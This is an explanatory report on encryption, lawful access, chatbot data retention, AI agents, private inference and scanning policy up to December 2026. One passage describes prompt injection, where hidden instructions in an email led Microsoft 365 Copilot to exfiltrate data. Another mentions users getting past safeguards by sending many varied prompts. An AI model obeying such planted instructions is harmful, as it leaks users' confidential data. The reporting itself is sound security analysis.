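Police can obtain chatbot records as well. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known case of US investigators using a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. The suspected administrator of a child-abuse website had mentioned two of his ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent. Investigators identified him from other clues, but the warrant shows that police can use an operator's logs to trace a piece of text to the person who wrote it.

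Conversations with a chatbot may have less legal protection than people expect. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities.

#### What business customers can now choose

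Many companies pay for "zero data retention", under which the operator discards each prompt after answering it, leaving no log that could end up in court. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models and began keeping their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. The rule overrode existing agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, someone trying to get past a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slightly different prompts, none of which looks alarming alone.

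Anthropic expected its data retention requirement to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a similar arrangement about two weeks later, after pressure from customers.

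The table compares the options described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

| Option | Where prompts are stored | Who can read the stored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Nobody, except reviewers of those images |
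| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or at OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer; OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic, default for its strongest models | At Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider, for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example when software flags a conversation |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer, who also reviews any alerts |

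Anthropic planned to introduce its new option in phases from autumn 2026. Eligible customers can use zero retention in the meantime, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* warns that the company may change or withdraw this arrangement.

When the logs move to the customer, the operator no longer holds the old prompts, which are what a thief or a court would most want. But the operator's computers still handle every new prompt in readable form, and its software still searches the stored prompts for signs of misuse. Customers must therefore trust that the software does only what the operator has promised.

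### Agents and end-to-end encryption

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, such as answering email or arranging a meeting. It needs access to the user's mail, files and calendar, and often to messages. An agent can defeat the purpose of end-to-end encryption without breaking it. The phone decrypts a message as usual, the agent reads it, and in most designs the agent then sends the text to an AI operator's server. The operator can then read the message, although the messaging company still cannot.

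If one person in a group conversation uses an AI agent that uploads messages, everyone's messages can be exposed to the agent's operator, and the others may never know. If each member of a ten-person group independently has a 20% chance of using such an agent, the chance that nobody does is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, has been the most prominent critic. At a conference in March 2025, she said that a useful agent would need something like full control of a device and would almost certainly send data to the cloud for processing. She warned that this would break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system. The operating system normally keeps apps out of each other's data, so developers can make promises about the security of their own apps. Signal's developers can't keep those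 promises if the operating system includes an agent that reads every app. In December 2025, Whittaker and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari called for agents to access an app only if its developers agree.

In May 2025 Signal had already begun blocking Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes pictures of the screen so that users can search what they have seen. Signal's Windows app uses a setting meant for copyrighted films, which makes its window appear blank in screenshots. Microsoft responded to the wider criticism of Recall by making it optional, encrypting the pictures and keeping them on the user's computer. These changes address the fear that Microsoft will read the pictures, but they don't protect people who message a Recall user, because their disappearing messages may remain in that user's saved pictures.

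Other companies have given users more control. WhatsApp lets anyone in a chat turn on a setting that stops the others from using the chat's messages with Meta's AI features. OpenAI lets people type passwords into its agent's browser without the company recording them. When it launched that agent in July 2025, Altman advised users to give it only the access that a task required. The advice is sensible, but many users will probably ignore it because an agent becomes more useful as it gains access to more of their lives.

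Whittaker's argument is weaker when users choose to share a message, because a recipient could always pass it on. It is much stronger for agents built into the operating system and switched on by default, which can copy every conversation without anyone deciding to share it.

Outsiders may also be able to take control of an agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security revealed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw and had patched three similar ones by early December 2026. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely to ever be fully solved.

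### Private inference

Private inference tries to let a cloud server answer a prompt without letting the operator read it. Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. Meta followed in April 2025 with Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Google in November 2025 with Private AI Compute. The details differ, but a request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The server starts up in sealed hardware, which encrypts or isolates its memory so that administrators cannot look inside. A chip computes a hash of the software that the server has loaded.
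2. The chip signs that hash together with a public key that belongs to the server. This signed statement is called an attestation, and it proves which code is running.
3. The user's device checks the signature. It also checks that the hash appears in a public log, to which the operator can add entries but from which it cannot remove them.
4. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the prompt with the server's public key. A relay run by another company passes it on, so the operator does not learn the user's internet address.
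5. The server decrypts the prompt inside the sealed hardware, runs the model, encrypts the answer and erases the conversation.

The log makes it difficult to spy on one person secretly. If an operator wrote a version of the software that saved someone's prompts, that person's device would refuse to use it unless the operator had put that version's hash in the log, where outsiders could notice it.

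#### What the user still has to trust

An attestation proves which code is running, but somebody still has to inspect that code to see whether it is safe. Apple publishes its server software for researchers to examine and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Google hired the security firm NCC Group, which found a timing leak that might in some circumstances reveal who had sent a request. NCC Group concluded that Google's design gives strong protection against outsiders and rogue employees, unless Google as a whole decides to expose the data.

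Users also have to trust the maker of their device, because the device checks the servers. With Apple, and often with Google, the same company makes the device and runs the servers. The size and timing of an encrypted answer's packets may still reveal its topic, as they do with ordinary chatbot traffic.

Researchers have repeatedly broken the sealed hardware. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and forged attestations. They could also make work appear to be running on a protected Nvidia chip when it was not. They did not test Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips.

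Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products are meant to prevent. That is reasonable for a company worried about remote hackers, but less reassuring for someone who wants protection from the operator, who has physical access to the machines. Users therefore depend on guards, cameras and inspections as well as on cryptography.

The sealed servers also depend on elliptic curves. Intel's chips sign their attestations with P-256, and AMD's chips, which Google and Meta use, sign theirs with P-384. Someone with a practical attack on P-256 could forge an attestation from an Intel server without touching the machine, and a user's device would then send its prompts to a computer that only appeared to be sealed.

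## Does AI codebreaking strengthen or weaken the case for lawful access?

AI codebreaking weakens the case for building access into encrypted services, because that access would depend on keys and hidden functions that AI makes easier to attack. It also does little for the police, who are the main people asking for access. An attack on elliptic curves would not open a locked phone, and an intelligence agency that had such an attack would rarely want to explain it to a court. For police, AI improves hacking a suspect's device under warrant more than any other way of getting readable data.

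### The dispute since 1993

Police and ministers point out that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, parcel or car. "The online world is no different," a British government spokesperson said, as quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). On this view, a company that sells a product that can't be searched even with a warrant has made a decision that belongs to elected governments and judges.

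Most cryptographers accept that police have a real problem but think nobody can confine built-in access to the authorities. Anyone who steals the key, bribes the person guarding it or finds a mistake in the design gets the same access as an officer with a warrant.

#### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the phone sent that call's key, encrypted under the chip's key, in an extra block of data. Police with a court order could collect both halves of the chip's key, recover the call's key and listen.

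The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to check the extra block for tampering. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. One in 65,536 does, and his equipment needed about 42 minutes to find one. Two users could then use the NSA's encryption without giving police access. Few people bought the phones anyway, and the government had largely given up on the scheme by 1996.

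#### "Keys Under Doormats"

Blaze was one of 15 specialists who set out the technical case against such schemes in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2015). They argued that giving the authorities access would reverse good practice, because forward secrecy depends on erasing keys that the police would want someone to keep. Providing access would also make already fragile systems more complex, and the stored keys would attract the world's best attackers. The specialists asked which governments would get access, because a company that decrypts messages for the US government will find it hard to refuse the Chinese government.

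Their paper shows that every known proposal had serious problems, but it does not prove that no acceptable design can exist. Supporters of access reply that companies already protect extremely valuable secrets, such as the keys that sign phone updates.

#### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone. Its software added delays between passcode guesses and might have erased the data after ten wrong guesses. Without those limits, an iPhone can test a passcode in about 80 milliseconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take less than 15 minutes.

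In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that removed an iPhone's limits on passcode guesses. The FBI said it wanted help with one phone and that Apple could keep the software. Apple replied that the software could be adapted for any similar phone and that other courts would ask for it. The FBI dropped the case in March after a contractor got into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the dispute.

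Two years later the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not asked everyone who might help before officials told the court that only Apple could. One contractor was already close to a solution. The case is evidence that police can sometimes do without a company's help, at least when the target is important enough to justify a large payment.

### How often does encryption stop an investigation?

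Nobody has a reliable count of how often encryption blocks investigators. The best long-running figures come from the US courts' annual reports on wiretaps. In 2019 judges authorised 3,225 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in 464 of them and could not read the messages in 438, or about 14% of the total.

That share could be too low, because police may not apply for a wiretap on an app whose messages they know they cannot read. It also doesn't measure how many cases failed, since investigators may have had witnesses, location records or the other person's phone.

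Official numbers have also been wrong. The FBI repeatedly said it had failed to get into nearly 7,800 devices in the year to September 2017. In May 2018 it admitted to counting some more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

Officials in Europe often point out that 85% of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, repeats the figure and sympathises with the police, but objects that some EU proposals "run headlong into the core principles" of cybersecurity. The 85% includes every case with a useful phone record or bank statement, so it measures how much police depend on digital evidence, not how often encryption keeps it from them. The European Commission says around 70% of popular chat platforms have end-to-end encryption, which suggests the problem is growing but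 doesn't show how many cases fail because of it.

### Four ways to get readable data

#### A provider's duty to decrypt

A provider that holds its users' keys can decrypt their data when a court orders it to. An end-to-end encrypted app would have to change its design first. It could keep a copy of every key, or encrypt each message's key a second time so that an official key can also decrypt it.

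Storing a copy of every message's key would be much easier than making those keys available at short notice to thousands of police forces while keeping them secret from everyone else. WhatsApp said in 2020 that it carried about 100 billion messages a day. At 32 bytes per key, a day's keys would take up 3.2 terabytes, which fits on one large disk.

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (Levy and Robinson, 2018), two officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested a way to avoid storing keys. The provider would silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat as an extra participant. This would not change the encryption itself, but the app would have to hide the extra person from its users, and the investigator would see only messages sent after being added.

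#### Scanning on the device

A phone could check pictures or messages before encrypting them and report anything suspicious. It would need a list of digital fingerprints to find known illegal pictures, and an AI model that classifies content to find new ones or detect an adult grooming a child. Either way, the software has to run on the phones of people nobody suspects.

#### Hacking under warrant

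Police can break into a device and read what its owner reads. They need an unrepaired flaw, a way to deliver the attack and legal authority to use it.

Their biggest known success was against EncroChat, a company whose encrypted phones were popular with organised criminals. In 2020 French police used the company's servers to send the phones software that copied their messages. According to Europol, the EU's police agency, this had led to 6,558 arrests by June 2023. The operation covered tens of thousands of phones, so hacking is not always limited to named suspects.

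#### Decryption by the state

The state can also attack the encryption itself, which for a seized device usually means guessing the passcode. At 80 milliseconds a guess, a six-digit iPhone passcode takes at most 22 hours to find, but a random passcode of six lower-case letters and digits can take up to five and a half years. Europol has run a decryption centre for such work since 2020.

Recovering the keys to intercepted messages is the only one of the four routes that a new attack on elliptic curves would directly improve. Such an attack would not help with most seized phones, because they encrypt their storage with AES.

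### Where policy stood in early December 2026

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Notice to Apple | Existence confirmed on 19 November; hearing on lawfulness expected in the first half of 2027 |
| EU | Technology roadmap on encryption | Promised for 2026 |
| EU | New decryption capacity for Europol | Research planned, for use after 2030 |
| EU | Permanent law on child-abuse material | Talks ended without agreement; interim law lasts until 3 April 2028 |
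| Canada | Bill C-22 | Passed by the Senate with amendments on 3 December; back with the House of Commons |
| US | Wiretap law for phone carriers | In force since 1994; excludes messaging services |

#### The United Kingdom

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to keep the ability to hand over readable data. The dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud storage on the user's own devices. Apple withdrew the option from British users in February 2025, after the Washington Post reported that the company had received a notice.

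Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that Britain had issued a new order in September. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026, according to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026).

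The government argued that even confirming that Apple had received a technical capability notice would damage national security. The tribunal disagreed and confirmed it on 19 November. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the text remains secret. The government told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help investigators. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), by the anoni.net community, found that people outside the UK could still turn on Advanced Data Protection two days after the ruling.

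#### The European Union

In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) promised a technology roadmap for 2026 that would identify ways for police to read encrypted data while "safeguarding cybersecurity and fundamental rights". An undated page on the Commission's website still describes the roadmap as future work. The Commission also plans to fund research into what the legal journal eucrim calls "next-generation" decryption for Europol. In June 2026 it proposed doubling Europol's staff and widening its data powers, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*. Police capacity to decrypt data is separate, however, from a power to make companies do it.

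The EU's 2022 proposal for a law on child-abuse material, which opponents call Chat Control, included scanning encrypted messages. Negotiators had provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted content from the proposal by late November 2026, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). They still disagreed about unencrypted services. The European Parliament wanted to allow scanning only of specific targets and with a judge's approval, but the Commission and national governments did not accept those limits, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

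Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposed law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The final round of talks was due on 8 December. The next day, Lekander (2026) reported in *EU's Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse* that the two sides had not agreed. In the meantime, an interim law adopted in July lets providers scan unencrypted content if they choose.

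#### Canada

Bill C-22 goes further than anything now under discussion in the EU. Its second part would let the cabinet require "core providers" to build and maintain ways for authorised people to get information. The public safety minister could order any other electronic service provider to do the same.

A provider could refuse an order that would make it introduce a "systemic vulnerability". *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III*, by Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026), argues that this safeguard may protect end-to-end encryption but offers little assurance for the encryption people use on ordinary websites. So an order could expose everything someone reads or types on those sites.

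On 3 December Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to stop anyone using this part of the bill to make a provider decrypt information or weaken its protection. The Senate rejected it 49 to 13. Senator Tony Dean had argued that the amendment would erode police powers, and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. When a colleague objected that it could not be both, he answered, "I obviously believe it can" (Geist, 2026, in *I Obviously Believe It Can*). Signal has told both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

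#### The United States

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires phone carriers to build wiretapping into their networks. Carriers don't have to decrypt a call unless they supplied the encryption and hold the key. Geist notes that CALEA expressly excludes messaging services, whereas Canada's bill copies CALEA's wording on decryption and applies it to those services.

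American officials have opposed access by foreign governments more firmly than they have opposed lawful access at home. Gabbard objected to Britain's order because it could expose Americans' data. In its December warning, the US government urged everyone to adopt encryption that no government is known to be able to break.

### Could AI decryption replace legal mandates?

If AI lets governments break encryption, they might not need to make companies weaken it. Police could rely on codebreaking only if they had recorded the right messages, could afford to decrypt them and could use the results in court.

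Suppose that recovering an elliptic-curve key costs $1 million, as in the earlier example. The average US wiretap cost about $75,000 in 2019, so one key would cost as much as about 13 wiretaps. Reading a whole conversation can require many keys. Signal's original design creates a new shared secret whenever the conversation changes direction, and each recovered key reveals two of those secrets. A chat that changed direction 200 times would therefore require about 100 keys, even if the police had recorded all of its encrypted traffic.

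An intelligence agency might pay that for a foreign minister's messages. It might also have recorded them already, because it collects traffic before it knows whose messages will matter. A police force usually begins intercepting only after it suspects someone, and its most common problem is getting into a phone it has already seized.

#### What a court needs to see

An agency can act on a decrypted message without telling anyone where it came from, but a prosecutor generally has to show that evidence is genuine and give the defence a fair chance to challenge it.

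A secret method can make it impossible for defendants to challenge the evidence against them. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website for sharing child-abuse images, and used a hacking tool to identify its visitors. When one defendant, Jay Michaud, asked to examine the tool, a judge ruled that he was entitled to see the code and later excluded the evidence because the government would not hand it over. Prosecutors dropped his case in 2017. In 2024, in a case about EncroChat, the EU's highest court ruled that judges must disregard evidence that is likely to be decisive if the defendant cannot effectively comment on it.

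British law adds another obstacle, because prosecutors generally can't use intercepted calls or messages in court. They could use many EncroChat messages because appeal judges decided in 2021 that the police had copied them from the phones' storage, not while the phones were sending them. A decrypted recording of internet traffic would probably count as intercepted, so detectives could use it to find leads but prosecutors couldn't show it to a jury.

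Evidence from a mathematical attack has one advantage over evidence from a hacking tool, because a court could check the recovered private key against the encrypted recording without learning how anyone found the key. Police could also give the court a hash of the recording before decrypting it, so the defence could confirm that nobody had altered it since. But producing the key would reveal that the government could break the elliptic curve behind it, and other targets would stop using that curve. For most crimes, an agency would prefer to lose the case than reveal this ability.

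Agencies can instead pass on a tip and leave the police to find other evidence. Reuters reported in 2013 that a US drug enforcement unit trained agents to hide the origin of such tips, even from judges. Hiding the origin lets agencies make some use of a secret attack, but it stops defendants from challenging how the investigation began.

#### Hacking as a substitute

Hacking is a more realistic alternative to mandates, because it works on data that a phone has already decrypted and can reach both old and new messages. In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues argued that police should use existing flaws instead of asking companies to create new ones, and should report the flaws they use so companies can fix them.

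Cost has kept the method out of most investigations. In 2024 one broker offered between $5 million and $7 million for a way into an iPhone. AI has made it much cheaper to find flaws, as OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel showed, although attacking a fully updated phone remotely requires combining several flaws. If prices fall far enough, ordinary police forces could afford tools that only rich agencies can buy now.

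Apple and Google can use the same models to find and repair those flaws first. Police would then need a constant supply of new ones and would have a reason not to report them. Robin Wilton of the Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, warned that the EU's plans could encourage this kind of hoarding (Jain, 2025, *EU Plans Lawful Access to Encrypted Data by 2030*). The damage from the NSA's leaked EternalBlue tool makes his warning hard to dismiss. Even so, an unreported flaw endangers people only until someone repairs it, whereas the law would require a provider to keep built-in access working.

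### Would AI attackers find the way in?

Opponents of access mandates argue that AI makes built-in access more dangerous than when governments first proposed it. The anoni.net community's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) reports that a researcher at Citizen Lab, which studies digital surveillance at the University of Toronto, argues that AI-driven threats have changed significantly since June 2026 and that communications systems should not be left with weaknesses. The argument assumes that access mechanisms contain mistakes or guarded secrets that attackers want, and that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

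A past case supports the first assumption. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders turned on wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek phone exchanges and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

#### Salt Typhoon

The largest known case involved the interception systems that CALEA requires. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into US phone companies and might have reached the systems the companies use to answer wiretap orders. In November, the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied many customers' call records and some information covered by court-ordered requests. The hackers had also intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine US phone companies among the victims.

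A list of wiretap targets is valuable to a foreign spy service because it may show which of its own agents the FBI is watching. A phone company has such a list on its network only because it must carry out wiretaps.

In December 2024 a CISA official advised Americans to use encrypted apps so that hackers who intercepted their messages could not read them. An FBI official recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that still lets a provider decrypt messages under a court order.

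Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence about AI and encryption than opponents of mandates sometimes suggest. Nobody has shown that the hackers used AI. They got in largely through stolen passwords and known flaws in network equipment, and could have taken most of the call records even if CALEA had never existed. The case does show that interception systems attract skilled attackers and that large, regulated companies can fail to protect those systems.

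#### Can defenders use the same tools?

The Canadian government says that C-22 does not require back doors and that providers may refuse to create a systemic vulnerability. Supporters can add that AI would let a provider test an access system thoroughly before using it. A model might well have caught the Clipper chip's weak checksum, just as models found the missing step in SpoC.

Secrecy hinders this defence. Blaze could examine Clipper, but the law would stop outsiders from examining a mechanism that a company built under a secret British or Canadian order. An attacker who obtains the software can run as many tests as they can afford.

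The word "systemic" is also hard to apply when AI changes so quickly. A provider might reasonably judge in June that only a handful of specialists could exploit a particular mechanism, but by December a model that anyone can download might be able to do it. A provider that accepted an order in good faith would need a way to reopen the question.

Companies already hold keys to a great deal of data, including ordinary email and most cloud backups. This usually does no serious harm, but keys are sometimes stolen. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department, and Microsoft never established how they got it. End-to-end encryption limits what such a theft can expose, and a duty to decrypt would remove that limit for the services it covers.

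#### One key worth breaking

AI codebreaking makes mandated access more dangerous in a way that *Keys Under Doormats* did not have to consider. Suppose a country requires an app with 10 million users to encrypt every message's key a second time, using one official elliptic-curve public key. Without that second copy, an attacker who pays $1 million to break each key can afford to read very few conversations. With it, the same $1 million buys the matching private key, which opens the messages of all 10 million users.

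The provider could protect the second copy with ML-KEM as well as an elliptic curve, and replace the official key every week. That would deal with the known mathematical threat and limit how much one key could open. It would not stop someone from stealing the keys, and a future attack on the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM would recreate the problem. On balance, AI makes this form of access clearly more dangerous. It makes less difference to a service that already holds its users' keys and answers individual warrants.

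### Will better encryption revive police demands?

The move to post-quantum cryptography could cut intelligence agencies off from any traffic protected by elliptic-curve cryptography that they can read now or hope to read soon. Some people expect governments to respond by demanding access through companies instead.

The opportunity to use quantum decryption for lawful access is already shrinking. Signal began adding post-quantum protection in 2023, and Apple added it to iMessage in 2024. The EU's timing is awkward because the Commission wants Europol to have new decryption capacity, including for quantum computing, after 2030, while EU guidance tells organisations to move high-risk uses to post-quantum cryptography by that year. Quantum decryption would then help Europol mainly with encrypted data recorded before the move and with anyone slow to upgrade.

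The expectation of new demands is less convincing, because the police could never read this traffic, and switching from elliptic curves to ML-KEM does not change that. Political pressure has followed the spread of default encryption, not improvements in its strength. FBI director James Comey began his campaign against "going dark" in October 2014, weeks after Apple announced that it could no longer unlock its newest phones. Britain's reported orders to Apple date from 2025, and Canada's government introduced C-22 in March 2026, months before anyone outside a few companies and agencies knew of the AI discovery.

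Intelligence agencies may still give the police more support on lawful access as they lose their own access. They could not easily give that reason in public without revealing what they had been able to read, so outsiders might see only that the agencies' support for old proposals had grown.

The migration also makes new access mandates easier to carry out, because companies are already rewriting the software that sets up encryption keys and a government could ask them to add an access function at the same time. But engineers are short of time and tested products, so an extra requirement would slow the migration that the NSA and Britain's NCSC are asking for. Ministers who want both would have to explain why companies should add a weakness during an urgent security fix.

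### Can scanning give access without decryption?

A phone can scan a picture before encrypting it, which seems to offer a compromise. The encryption stays intact, an AI model checks the picture, and nobody reads a message unless the model finds something illegal. Supporters believe this protects children without giving the police access to everyone's conversations.

The digital-rights group EFF rejects the distinction and argues that on-device scanning circumvents encryption and "creates new vulnerabilities". Whoever controls the list of forbidden material can add to it, and users could not easily tell whether a fingerprint matched an abuse image or a political cartoon.

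Apple's experience shows how hard it is to build a narrow scanning system. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones would compare photos with fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches. Within two weeks, researchers had copied the fingerprinting program from a phone and produced a meaningless grey image with the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

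AI models that look for new child abuse images or grooming have to assess material nobody has classified before, and even a very accurate model would produce many false alarms. If people sent a billion pictures a day and the model wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 innocent pictures daily. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 reports in all of 2024 through the American clearing house that collects them, and concluded that nearly half did not concern a crime under German law.

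The model also has to run on phones that criminals own. They can copy it and use their own AI to alter a picture until the model doesn't flag it, or encrypt the picture with another program before opening the app. Scanning would work best against people who don't know about it or don't take precautions. That includes some abusers, so it would catch some of them, but it would have to check everyone.

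Scanning is also a poor substitute for the access that police seek with a warrant. It searches everybody's messages for one kind of content, whereas a detective investigating a murder wants all of a suspect's messages. The European Parliament has demanded that scanning be limited to specific targets and approved by a judge. This would make scanning more like an ordinary warrant, but it would also remove most of its ability to find unknown offenders.

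Unlike scanning, personal AI agents may let police obtain one named person's messages without a law that weakens encryption. If an agent uploads its user's messages to an AI operator, investigators can get them from the operator with a warrant, as they already do with chatbot logs. An operator that processed the messages only on the phone, or in sealed servers that erase them, would have nothing to hand over. Governments might then order it to keep a readable copy, which would bring AI operators into the same dispute that Apple is having with Britain.
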